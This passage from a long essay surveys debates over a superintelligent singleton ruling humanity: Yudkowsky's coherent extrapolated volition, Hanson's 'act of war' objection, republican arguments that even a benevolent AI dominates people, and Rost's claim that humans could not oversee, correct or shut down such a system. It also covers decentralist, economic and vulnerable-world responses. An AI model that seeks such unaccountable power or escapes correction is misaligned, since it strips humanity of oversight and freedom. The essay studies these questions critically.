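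This should persuade anyone who doesn't know whose programmers will build the AI first, but it is less likely to persuade a programmer who already has the AI and is sure of his own values. Yudkowsky wasn't that sure of his, and expected that if he wrote down ten rights for humanity, he would get at least three wrong.

A reader of *What I Think, If Not Why* observed that the programmers would still design the process by which the AI chose the rules, so a very small group of specialists would be changing the fate of the human race. Yudkowsky had admitted this in 2004, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He hoped that handing them over would at least give people less reason to fight over who built the AI.

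### How the AI would work out what humanity wants

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky introduces it with a man called Fred (not Fred the Deranged), who has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so his extrapolated volition is for box B. Someone who wanted to help could tell him, let him look inside, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond, or let him make the mistake so that he learns to be more careful.

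To extrapolate the wishes of a whole species, the AI would start with a model of each person's mind and predict how that person's wishes would change. Some would change because the person learned new facts, as Fred's would, and others because the person thought for longer. A man who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week of thought, find a way to get it with three ropes and a teddy bear.

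People also have wishes they would rather not have. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve, claiming that somebody has to stop Steve from hurting people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become a person who doesn't hate anyone. If he became that person, the plan would horrify him. The AI therefore wouldn't count the murder as part of what Fred wants. It would also predict how people would influence one another as they grew, because nobody develops their values alone.

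The AI would keep track of how much to trust these predictions. Yudkowsky calls a prediction distant if it would be hard to explain to the person as he is now. Fred would accept the news about the diamond at once, but he might need years of education to see why he should want something else, and some of his predicted wishes might never make sense to his present self. Yudkowsky uses "spread" when a person's wishes could go several ways, and "muddle" when they contradict each other, like those of a man who will complain whether or not he gets a banana.

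The AI would then look for wishes that people share. It would consider how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky expected a good deal of agreement, partly because hatreds cancel out while goodwill adds up. Israelis and Palestinians may wish each other harm, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everybody well. This is more a hopeful analogy than evidence. If humanity turned out not to want anything coherent, the AI was supposed to stop without doing any damage rather than force an answer.

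It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. An AI that followed this principle would rarely push people towards a particular life, but it might quite often stop them from doing things they would regret.

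CEV would only be the starting point. Once the AI knew what humanity wanted, it might replace itself with a constitution, a legislature, a different AI or nothing at all. Yudkowsky guessed that people would choose a small set of background rules over an AI that managed every detail of their lives. He left this guess out of the starting design because it would add complexity, might be wrong, and would be hard to remove later. Two days after he first wrote the essay, he also moved the principle about prevention out of the starting design, because an AI that had to compromise at every step might never manage to replace a bad design.

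### Why not give each person what they want?

Alternatively, the AI could extrapolate each person separately and let nobody affect anyone else without consent. This resembles the Sysop, and Yudkowsky had once been a libertarian of that sort, but by 2004 he was no longer sure. His main argument was that humanity could decide together to let everyone go their own way, but people whom the AI had already separated would have no way to decide together to undo it, so any mistake the programmers had made in drawing the boundaries between people would be permanent.

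Yudkowsky also worried about people who couldn't yet, or could no longer, speak for themselves. As far as anyone can tell, a six-month-old baby doesn't want to become an adult human; that idea comes from its genes and its parents. An AI that extrapolated only the baby's own mind might turn it into a strange super-infant. A person with Alzheimer's disease might not want a rescue that nearly everyone else would want for them. Yudkowsky thought most people would step in, and that people can sometimes affect one another without consent and without disaster.

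Christian Rovner, a libertarian, told Yudkowsky that he was uncomfortable with a system that could let a majority coerce a few. Rovner said that he didn't impose his libertarianism on others, since libertarianism is about not imposing anything. Yudkowsky answered that Rovner only had to go one step further and not impose it on humanity either. Yudkowsky admitted that if libertarianism was correct, he was wrong to design something that allowed coercion. But he didn't know that it was correct, and his design could still lead to a libertarian world if people wanted one. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a collective decision can also rule out later choices. Yudkowsky himself thought that humanity might use CEV to adopt a bill of rights that nobody could repeal, and it might just as well adopt something worse.

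Yudkowsky gave a worse example, in which 80% of people would still be selfish after all that learning and thinking. They might agree that anyone who owns a computer may do anything with it, including creating conscious beings and torturing them. None of the voters would suffer, so only the remaining 20% would object. Yudkowsky refused to rule this out in the design, because a programmer who plans to correct humanity's answer has little reason to ask for it.

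Instead, he suggested that a Last Judge might look at the predicted outcome and say only yes or no. In his words, "steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not". But a judge could reject a good future because it was unfamiliar. For example, an American of 1800 might have been appalled by the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people.

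### Respect, or a deeper paternalism?

If Fred would ask for box B as soon as he heard where the diamond was, giving it to him hardly overrides him. A soft paternalist who holds a man back from a damaged bridge makes a similar guess, that the man wouldn't want to cross if he knew about the damage. But usually someone could just tell Fred where the diamond is, so nobody would have to guess. Prediction matters most when Fred hears the facts and still disagrees.

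Yudkowsky thought that a human friend should then give way, because people are bad at extrapolating and have a strong urge to run each other's lives. For the same reasons, nobody should believe a politician who claims to know what Fred really wants while Fred protests. He didn't think the rule about giving way applied to a superintelligence. Suppose a genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, and Fred tells it to stop talking back and obey. Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between granting a wish that kills Fred and shooting him.

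The genie example is a good argument for withholding help, but it doesn't show that the genie may also stop Fred from getting himself killed on his own. Stopping him would require force, and nobody accuses a person of murder for failing to use it.

Predicting that people would agree is also different from having their agreement. Even if your neighbour correctly predicts that you would sell him your house after enough thought, he can't just leave you the money and move in. On Dworkin's definition, interfering with you for your own good without your consent is paternalism, however accurately someone has predicted your answer. Feinberg would generally object to it, unless your refusal wasn't voluntary enough. Conly might not, because she cares more about whether people reach their own goals.

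Yudkowsky described in several ways what goes wrong when Fred takes box A. Fred is less happy, he regrets his choice, he doesn't get what he was after, and he would have chosen differently if he had known more. All of these are true of Fred, but the first three don't apply to the man who wants permanent bliss. After the operation he will be as happy as anyone can be, he will never regret it, and he will have exactly what he asked for. The AI could object only by predicting that he would have chosen differently if he had known more or been more the person he wished to be. That improved man will never exist if the operation goes ahead, and the AI would be siding with him against the actual man, both before and after the operation.

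The man might not even learn why the AI had stopped him. Yudkowsky suspected that it would hurt people if the AI argued with them or showed its reasoning, because they would start asking it for answers instead of inventing their own philosophies. He didn't want them to treat it as a moral authority, and he saw no obligation to agree with it. He also wanted it to respond to protest, and wrote, "If we scream, the rules change". But this was a promise to humanity as a whole, and one man who thought the AI had misread him would find it hard to prove.

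This is much less troubling if the AI extrapolates humanity's wishes once, to choose a few general rules, than if it consults its model of you every time you make a decision. Yudkowsky expected something closer to the first. He guessed that people would want "emergency first aid" from the AI but would prefer to decide the rest of their future themselves, and that they would eventually be wise enough to vote directly. Until then, some people would live under rules they would have voted against, as the losers of an ordinary election do, but without having had a vote.

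### "An act of war"

In their December 2008 debate, Hanson described Yudkowsky's plan as "a God to rule us all", built by a small team of geniuses to love whatever they told it to love. Hanson expected the future to grow out of competition among many parties, with values continuing to change and some property rights surviving. Yudkowsky replied in *What I Think, If Not Why* that a superintelligence that improved the rules and then faded away would hardly be a god ruling over people, unless one also counts the fact that humans now age and die as a malevolent god.

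Hanson answered that it made no difference how indirectly Yudkowsky made his choice. Whether a man loves Suzy or whichever woman a panel of judges picks for him, the love is still his. Likewise, an AI that loved whatever humanity would choose would still be Yudkowsky's idea of what an AI should love. Hanson added that many people wouldn't be grateful for such an AI and would see the attempt to build it as "an act of war against them".

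Yudkowsky compared himself to someone who divides a pie into equal shares. Such a person acts on his own preference for fairness, but he is not on the same moral level as someone who takes the whole pie. Yudkowsky added that, by Hanson's logic, George Washington was a tyrant who happened to want democracy. A reader objected that Washington had fought a war of secession and later crushed the Whiskey Rebellion, a revolt by farmers against the new government's demands. Washington's example therefore supports Hanson as much as Yudkowsky, because even a fair system may need force against people who never agreed to it.

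Another reader thought CEV had always been Yudkowsky's answer to Hanson's worry, because the AI would shut itself down if it discovered that too many people felt too strongly that the project was an attack. This offers some protection, but people would have to let the AI run before they found out whether their objection counted. It also depends on what they would think after reflection, which may differ from what they think now.

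Hanson pointed out that if the AI took two years to grow powerful and others noticed it after one, they would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky said that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unheard of. However, secrecy would make the project look even more like an act of war to anyone who found out.

Phil Goetz, who also took part in the discussion of *What I Think, If Not Why*, thought that extrapolation would restrict how values develop. He believed that competition between groups with different values had improved those values, and that ending it would be disastrous. He argued that people with several good solutions to a problem might blend them and test the blend against the originals, but shouldn't throw the originals away. He asked whether CEV could lead humanity to abandon CEV. Under the 2004 design it could, but a single AI would still make the first prediction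 of what humanity wanted, with no rival prediction to compare it with.

The case against leaving values to competition is that it might produce values nobody alive today would care for. Yudkowsky put this to Hanson and asked for an example of a change he would accept. Hanson imagined people living as computer emulations of human brains, who would be only mildly upset at dying if recent copies of them survived. He could see why they would feel that way, and it didn't seem terrible to him.

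When Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he would do with unlimited power, Hanson imagined a ring of power on a pedestal with a dozen people around it. If they couldn't make a deal, and he thought he would use the ring better than whoever was about to grab it, he would grab it himself. He accepted that the others might consider this an act of war and kill him before he reached it. Once he had the ring, he would think very carefully, work out whom to ask for advice, and listen to them.

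Yudkowsky called this something of an evasion. Hanson replied that he approved of Yudkowsky's working on such plans, but complained that if enough people overestimated the chance of this scenario, they would neglect other important ones. Yudkowsky then asked, out of curiosity, what Hanson would advise if the economist Tyler Cowen had the ring. Hanson recommended "no sudden moves" and very careful thought before acting, and asked whether they couldn't put off thinking about the problem until it arose.

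Hanson's advice, like CEV, would put off the decision about what the world should be like until someone has thought about it properly. Under CEV the AI does most of the thinking and might finish in an afternoon. Cowen and his advisers might take years, and people would keep dying of diseases that the ring could cure. But the delay would give other people time to find out what Cowen was planning and tell him what they thought of it.

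## The case against having such a ruler in either role

Some critics object to a superintelligence having such power at all, whether it only polices how people treat one another or also intervenes for their own good. Republican philosophers hold that people can't be free under a ruler they can't check, however kind it is. Decentralists think many independent agents who keep one another in check would be safer than any single authority.

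### Kind masters

A slave whose master is kind and never gives him an order is free in the sense that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, because nobody obstructs him. Philip Pettit, the leading modern theorist of republican liberty (named after an old tradition of political thought, not the American party), thinks the slave isn't free, because the master could interfere at any moment. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, explains that the slave will probably arrange his life so as not to give the master a reason to interfere, which lets the master control him without interfering.

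Pettit says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary when the person affected has no control over it, so someone can interfere without dominating. Pettit's example is an alcoholic who is grateful to you for locking up his drink. If he asked you to do it and can have the key back, you don't dominate him.

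The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this theory to superintelligence in 2023. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had once said that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow's answer is that the pets of kind owners are still pets. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, breaks his argument into steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. People should want to be free.
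2. If they want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate them.
4. So they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Most of the dispute is about the third step. A friendly AI would interfere only for people's good, but so would a benevolent dictator. Sparrow argues that it wouldn't be enough for the AI to ask people what they wanted before it acted, because what ultimately checks a government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. He also doubts that its makers could guarantee that it could never want to harm anyone, and he isn't sure that something with such fixed desires would count as an agent. Luck sees some merit in that last doubt but thinks it can be taken too far, since most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents.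 Luck allows, though, that something incapable of many more desires might not be an agent.

Pettit also suggests testing whether citizens are free by asking if they can look one another in the eye, rich or poor, without needing to bow to anyone. Sparrow thinks people would have strong reason to flatter a superintelligence, much as dogs try to please whoever feeds them.

### Does a restrained ruler dominate less?

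A night watchman would let the man who wants permanent bliss have his operation. But he would have it only because the watchman had decided not to stop him, and if the watchman changed its mind, he could do nothing. On Pettit's definition, the watchman dominates him as much as a guardian with the same power would, even though the guardian interferes more.

Pettit thinks domination comes in degrees, depending partly on how many choices it covers. A watchman that couldn't interfere in private choices would therefore dominate people less than a guardian would. Forethought's nightwatchmen, which would provably stick to a narrow code, are meant to be like this. But a watchman that could interfere and never did would look the same from the outside, and people would need to know which kind they had.

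Restraint also has a drawback by republican standards, because Pettit wants the state to protect people from private masters as well as to limit itself. The 2025 night watchman would leave a wife at the mercy of her husband if her country's laws did. Nozick's free system would let a man sell himself into slavery. A more active ruler could free these people from their masters, but it would then be everyone's master. So the republican view favours a restrained singleton less clearly than libertarians might expect.

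Yudkowsky's idea of a superintelligence that improves the rules of the world and then fades away does better on domination, because rules with no will behind them, like gravity, dominate nobody. Hamilton reports a related argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who think algorithms could reduce domination in government because they have no will of their own, leave less to officials' discretion, and don't become harsher when hungry, as a human might. But Sparks and Jayaram add that citizens need equal influence over the people in charge of an algorithm, or it may carry out its creators' will. A superintelligence that gave everyone an equal say in the new rules and then vanished might leave people free. If it stayed and changed the rules whenever people screamed, their freedom would depend on whether it reliably responded.

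### Would a right to object be enough?

Pettit thinks a government's power isn't arbitrary, and so doesn't dominate its citizens, if they share control of it equally and can effectively contest what it does. A singleton might therefore escape Sparrow's objection by letting people appeal against its decisions, amend its duties and remove it. The major powers could amend or retire the 2025 night watchman if they all agreed, but that gives control to a few governments and very little to anyone else.

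In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) doubts that wider control would work either. Theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. A central bank knows more about money than the legislators who set it up, but they can monitor it, judge its performance and take its powers away. A superintelligence would understand the legislators far better than they understood it.

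Rost tests a superintelligence with a limited mandate against six requirements, among them accountability, non-domination, and the ability of the governed to correct it or shut it down, and finds that it fails four for structural reasons. Rost thinks better institutions might repair two of these failures, but that preventing domination would require new political theory. The requirements would also stop working as separate safeguards, because they would all rely on the same human ability to oversee the superintelligence. If one failed, the others probably would too. Today, by contrast, if a minister deceives parliament, a court may still catch him.

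A formal power to remove a superintelligent ruler could give people little control over it. Suppose they vote every ten years on whether to keep it, and it always wins. They may be voting for it because it rules well or because it is extremely persuasive, and they might not be able to tell which.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a way around part of this problem. He thinks an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They don't have to understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record for themselves. This seems easier with a watchman than with a guardian. Anyone can notice that there hasn't been a war for fifty years, but it is much harder to tell whether a woman is better off because her guardian talked her out of a marriage.

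If people could remove the AI even against its will, it wouldn't be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because whoever held the off switch would be supreme. If all of humanity held the switch equally, the arrangement would resemble a world republic with a very capable civil servant, which a republican could accept. If six governments held it, everyone else would still have masters.

### Is it always bad to have a master?

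Replying to Sparrow, Luck grants that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but questions whether that would be so bad. Luck considers God in place of the AI, using the philosopher Richard Swinburne's account of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Nobody could overthrow such a being or meet it as an equal. If Sparrow is right, people should hope that no such God exists, which Luck expects many of them to find hard to accept.

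Some people do accept it, and the comparison proves nothing to them. Trying to build a God is also riskier than hoping that one exists, because a failed attempt could produce something much worse than no God.

Luck's other argument, which doesn't depend on religion, compares two futures. In the first, a superintelligence that can't act against humanity's interests helps people become rich, decadent and fearful. To protect their luxuries, they attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten them, and eventually destroy or dominate all other sentient life. The second future is the same, except that the AI is able to stop them and does. The second future is better, even though its AI dominates humanity. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have under a ruler that would interfere only when it was right to do so. Parents have this kind of power over their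 children, and the philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that they should, because children would lose more important things, such as intimacy with their parents, if nobody had it.

The alien example supports only a peacekeeper, because the AI in it steps in to protect others. The comparison with parents would support a guardian, but Luck admits that children are vulnerable in ways that adults aren't. Luck also isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of master.

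Luck compares developing AI to taking a flight. People accept the risk of a crash because they will probably arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that ended with everyone's release after a few traumatic days, they could decide to stay home without working out the odds. Sparrow thinks that life under a friendly superintelligence would be like the hijacking, and that a concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to such an AI. But people might board even that plane to escape an approaching war, and the argument assumes, as Luck notes in passing, that the alternatives aren't worse.

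### Civilisation as the superintelligence

The decentralists think there is a better alternative. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, written by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann for the Foresight Institute, a think tank for future technologies, argues that civilisation as a whole is already a superintelligence.

They support this with a thought experiment that Mark Miller and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler devised in 1988, in which someone seals something in a box and passes problems and rewards through a window. A box of algae and fish can turn light into chemical energy but will pay little attention to the rewards. A box with an intelligent person in it solves a much broader range of problems, and one containing an industrial civilisation solves vastly more.

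Civilisation tends to grow in some directions rather than others, even though it has no goal. People make a voluntary deal only if they all expect to gain from it, so such deals tend to leave some people better off and nobody worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. There are exceptions, because a deal can harm people who aren't part of it, such as those who live downwind of a factory. But over thousands of years people have developed laws and customs that strengthen the tendency. Peterson and colleagues would bring AIs into this system as more participants, with many owners and many different aims, and none strong enough to dominate the rest.

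They agree with Bostrom that a sudden takeover by one AI is more likely than a gradual transition. But they argue that people who can control the first superintelligence well enough to give it the right goal can also stop it from taking over, and should do that instead. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that the AI will be benevolent, but it doesn't settle what to do about the second superintelligence, whose makers may be less careful. The three would rely on other AIs to contain it, which would work only if enough of them existed in time.

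Opponents of such a ruler also think the search for a perfect one repeats an old mistake. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that political thought made progress when people stopped asking who should rule and asked whether there had to be a single ruler. A benevolent ruler needs an account of what people want or should want. Philosophers have disagreed about that for thousands of years, so it seems unwise to make everyone's safety depend on the answer.

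One critic replied that voluntary dealings have been great for humans but not for orangutans, who aren't much good at taking part in human society, and that humans might be in the same position in an economy run by AIs. Peterson and colleagues accept that human skills may become nearly worthless. They suggest a one-time distribution, carried out gradually, of tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space, so that people could live as owners instead of workers.

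This would give people something to sell, but not the judgement to sell it well. The same critic pointed out that humans make systematic mistakes, so their deals with a superintelligence might not make them better off. Someone who traded a galaxy for a lifetime of perfect entertainment, for example, would have consented to the trade. If an order based on consent has to protect people from such offers, it needs something like a guardian.

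### Striking first

A government that expects its rival to build an all-powerful AI next year has a reason to attack this year. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann consider this one of the main dangers of aiming for a singleton. The danger exists even if such an AI is impossible, as long as governments believe it can be built. Suppose a government thinks permanent subjection would be three times as bad as a war. If it must either start a war or risk subjection, it will attack once it puts the chance of a successful takeover above one in three.

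A rival's promise to build a night watchman rather than a guardian makes little difference, because nobody can hold it to the promise afterwards. Hanson similarly said that many people would see the attempt to build such an AI as an act of war. The 2025 proposal tries to avoid the problem by having the major powers agree on a night watchman together. This agreement removes the motive to attack only if every country with nuclear weapons joins and believes that the others aren't cheating.

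### Rivals and resistance

A world of many AIs might be dangerous even without a war, if some of them don't care about people. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) asks how badly such AIs would behave. Economists have found that people often cooperate without a state to enforce their agreements, and Thompson applies some of their reasoning to an AI that wants zinc for paperclips and doesn't care about the humans who own the zinc.

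If people can punish theft at a cost they are willing to bear, the AI will buy the zinc. If it is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby, people can move to a rival's territory. Let S be what the AI gains by taking everything now, s what it gets in each later period after people have left, and T what it gets in every period if it takes only enough that they stay. Its patience is δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values the next period compared with this one. It will hold back if

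δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

A ruler that can either seize 100 tonnes now and 10 a year afterwards, or take 40 a year indefinitely, will choose the 40 if its discount factor δ, the weight it gives next year's take relative to this year's, is at least two thirds. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can live for a very long time.

The same inequality applies when there is only one AI and people can't leave, since people who lose everything stop producing much. This AI would be a "rational autocrat" that taxes its subjects and might promise to keep the tax fixed so that they work harder. In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People could then produce just enough to live on until it paid them in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient.

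On this model, one reason to prefer several AIs to one is that people who can leave one AI for another have some protection that doesn't depend on anyone's kindness. But this protection works only while humans have something the AIs want. Thompson argues that even an AI that was better at everything might leave mining to people and spend its own time on harder problems. But it might equally well build mining robots and use the land that people live on. Thompson also accepts that the autocrat could be a slave-owner who keeps his slaves healthy because they are worth more that way, an outcome Pettit would be unlikely to consider a success.

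The anarchist and transhumanist William Gillis (2018), reviewing Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, is more hopeful about resistance and thinks people should ask how to resist a superintelligence rather than how to control one. Gillis argues that even a "superintelligent Stalin" couldn't calculate how to satisfy billions of complicated people, and would have the same difficulty predicting how they would fight it. New technology also gives rebels more ways to attack, and a ruler has to defend against all of them. People don't need to outwit the AI as long as they are unruly enough that a fight isn't worth its while, just as humans run away from wasps despite being far cleverer.

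Gillis would try to prevent such a ruler from arising by rewarding people who share their discoveries and severely punishing any attempt to gain power that no one could challenge. Gillis also sees control itself as dangerous, because a state that can watch everyone closely enough to suppress inventions can also suppress its opponents, and the methods that would enslave an AI would work on humans too.

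Sandberg had raised a similar computing problem for the Sysop in 2001. The problem is a reason to doubt that a guardian could run everyone's life well, but a ruler doesn't need perfect predictions to win a war, just as chess programs beat every human without having solved chess. And if technology gives small groups an advantage when they attack large powers, it helps terrorists as much as freedom fighters.

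### Could a ruler hold itself together?

In Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), Wolf Tivy argues that nobody needs to prevent a singleton, because it would fall apart on its own. To last, it would have to keep its original values and remain a single agent, and Tivy thinks it could do neither.

A successful value system changes the world until its concepts no longer fit. Americans have valued liberty since the eighteenth century, but they no longer agree on what it means. A superintelligence would change the world much faster, and would have to revise its values or apply them to things they were never meant for. It would also need specialised parts, much as a state needs an army and a treasury, and each part would seek more resources. States hold together partly because they have enemies, but a dominant superintelligence would have none, so its parts would compete with each other and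 sometimes fight. Tivy adds that researchers spent twenty years looking for a mathematical design for an agent that would provably keep its goals and cooperate with its copies, and didn't find one.

Tivy's argument works better against a perfect singleton than against one that lasts a few centuries. Human officials have careers and families of their own, whereas an AI could staff its treasury with copies of itself. The mathematical results that Tivy cites, such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, limit what a formal system can prove about itself, but they don't show that two copies of the same program will go to war. If Tivy is right, though, people should worry about their ruler splitting, because the fighting would happen where they live.

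Tivy's conclusion is also discouraging for decentralists. Tivy expects an endless struggle under "the law of the jungle" if there is no singleton, and thinks AI that can do everything humans can will eventually cause human extinction.

### When anyone can destroy a city

Decentralists need a world where many independent groups can have powerful technology without destroying everyone. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what happens if that isn't possible. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

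Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could have built one by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could hardly have kept this secret, since he would have had to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing. A government could have closed every physics department, but some of the expelled students would have worked out why. It could have confiscated all glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. His optimistic version ends with ruined cities, constant police raids and on-the-spot executions.

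Even if only one person in a hundred million wanted to blow up a city and could do it in a kitchen, a world of 8 billion would have about 80 such people. Voluntary dealings would not stop them, because they aren't trying to reach an agreement with anyone.

The hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, nothing reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

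Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true. If it is true, the general remedy is real-time surveillance of everyone, everywhere, which would sometimes have to be in place before the dangerous technology is invented. Narrower measures could help with particular threats. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody needed a machine to make it at home.

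Even if the hypothesis is true, it supports only the policing role. It gives a reason to watch for people building bombs in their kitchens, but not to stop people from ruining their own lives. The policing also doesn't have to be done by an AI, or by a single ruler, if some other arrangement can police small groups equally well.

### A shield without a ruler

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a response to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper, Hanson doubts Bostrom's premise that technology is making this kind of mass destruction easier, and he warns against relying too much on governance. Gillis thinks the surveillance would be the greater danger, because a state that had it could preserve itself for ever at the cost of everyone's freedom.

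Peterson and colleagues take the threat more seriously. They think preventing attacks with engineered germs or molecular machines would require about as much monitoring as a surveillance state, but that officials wouldn't have to spy on everybody. One alternative is to let citizens watch the officials too, which would curb abuses but destroy privacy. They prefer an automatic network that reveals nothing to any human unless it detects something on a list agreed in advance.

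William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, started an early experiment of this kind, a programme called ThinThread. It encrypted the data it collected about individuals, and analysts could read a person's data only if a judge found probable cause to link that person to a serious crime. The agency cancelled ThinThread shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually adopted a similar system without those protections. So the method is feasible, but an agency under pressure may well prefer a system that lets it see more.

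They would act on what the network detects by using what Drexler in 1986 called an active shield, a worldwide system of machines that stop attacks as they begin. The machines would also monitor each other and disable any that malfunctioned. The designs would be public, and all the major powers would switch the shield on together, so nobody would have to trust any single institution.

Peterson and colleagues write that the shield would hold "an effective monopoly of force" and use it to enforce "rules of voluntarism". That is very close to a night watchman, and if nobody could defeat the shield, it might well be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Their objection is to putting a single mind in charge. With many machines under public rules, one fault or one corrupt official would do less damage. But an ordinary person could not defy either the shield or the Sysop, and if nobody could change the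 shield's rules, a republican would object to both for the same reason.

The shield also doesn't remove the danger of a first strike. Engineers could design it long before anyone could build it, and whichever country could build its machines first might use them to attack instead of waiting for the others. Even a country that didn't want a war might attack for fear that another would. The three authors call this a Hobbesian trap and say they see no simple answer.

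## Where one person's life ends and another's begins

A singleton that only polices how people treat one another needs a way to tell what concerns other people from what doesn't. Almost everything people do affects someone else. If the man who wants permanent bliss has his operation, his mother may be heartbroken, his employer will lose a worker, and some of his neighbours will hate the idea. If all of this counted as affecting others without their consent, any of these people could veto the operation.

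The economist Amartya Sen (1971) raised this problem in a reply to two critics of his paper *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). The critics thought that liberal principles did not apply to choices that affected other people's welfare. Sen answered that this kind of liberalism would defend a person's freedom only until somebody objected, and he called it an "empty box". An interaction-only rule therefore has to ignore some effects on other people. Disapproval seems the easiest to ignore, but Sen's original paper shows that ignoring it can lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than an available alternative.

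### The prude and the lewd reader

Sen began by arguing that society should protect modest freedoms, such as having pink walls when most people would prefer white ones, or sleeping on your back or your belly whatever your neighbours think. He then proved that even a tiny amount of this freedom can conflict with a principle almost everyone accepts, which is that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should prefer it too.

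His theorem is about rules that turn individual preferences into a ranking of options for society as a whole. He wanted such a rule to meet three conditions:

1. It works for any preferences that people might have.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, it ranks that option higher. Economists call this the weak Pareto principle.
3. At least two people each have one private matter, meaning a pair of options that society ranks as that person does, whatever anyone else wants.

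Sen proved that no rule can meet all three.

His best-known example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Either a prude reads it (a), a lewd man reads it (b), or nobody does (c).

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | c: nobody reads it | a: the prude reads it | b: the lewd man reads it |
| Lewd man | a: the prude reads it | b: the lewd man reads it | c: nobody reads it |

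The prude would rather suffer through the book himself than think of the lewd man enjoying it. The lewd man would like to read it, but he would enjoy the prude's discomfort even more.

Whether the prude reads the book is the prude's business, so society must rank c above a. Whether the lewd man reads it is his own business, so society must rank b above c. Both men prefer a to b, so society must also rank a above b. Writing ">" for "ranks above", this gives

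c > a > b > c.

The ranking is circular, so whichever option a ruler picks, another ranks above it. If the ruler lets each man decide for himself, the lewd man reads the book, though both men would rather the prude had read it.

A cycle can arise even when the two private matters share no option. Nozick gives an example with four options in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Suppose Ann may decide between X and Y, and Ben between Z and W. From best to worst, Ann ranks the options W, X, Y, Z, and Ben ranks them Y, Z, W, X. Both prefer W to X and Y to Z. Ann's right to decide puts X above Y, and Ben's puts Z above W, which gives the cycle W > X > Y > Z > W.

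A singleton could run into this conflict if it promised everyone a private sphere and also tried to carry out wishes that people share, as it would under CEV. Sen noticed that one person can prevent it. Chang (2000) explains in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* that if somebody prefers the outcome in which everyone minds their own business, people are no longer unanimous, and the Pareto principle doesn't apply. Among billions of people there would surely be one who does. But CEV doesn't require unanimity, so a lone dissenter wouldn't stop it from acting on what nearly everyone wanted.

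List (2004) argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* that republicans face a version of the same paradox, because Pettit's idea of freedom is formally very similar to Sen's third condition.

### Rights that remove options, and rights that people can waive

Nozick thought Sen had misunderstood what a right is. On his view, a right lets a person settle some feature of the world, and society then chooses among whatever options remain. The right doesn't move any option up or down society's ranking. If you have a right to live in New York or Massachusetts and you pick Massachusetts, nobody needs to rank the worlds in which you live in New York. In Sen's example, the prude decides not to read the book, which rules out a, and the lewd man decides to read it, which rules out c. Only b remains, so society has nothing left to decide. The economist Kotaro Suzumura traces a series of later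 game-theoretic theories of rights to Nozick's passage.

This suits an interaction-only singleton, because it only has to stop people from interfering with each other's choices and never has to rank whole worlds. But both men still like the outcome less than *a*.

In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed solving this problem by letting people waive their rights. The prude can then promise to read the book in return for the lewd man's promise not to, and both will be better off. Chang defends this solution because a liberal who cancelled the deal to protect the two men from their own preferences would be acting paternalistically.

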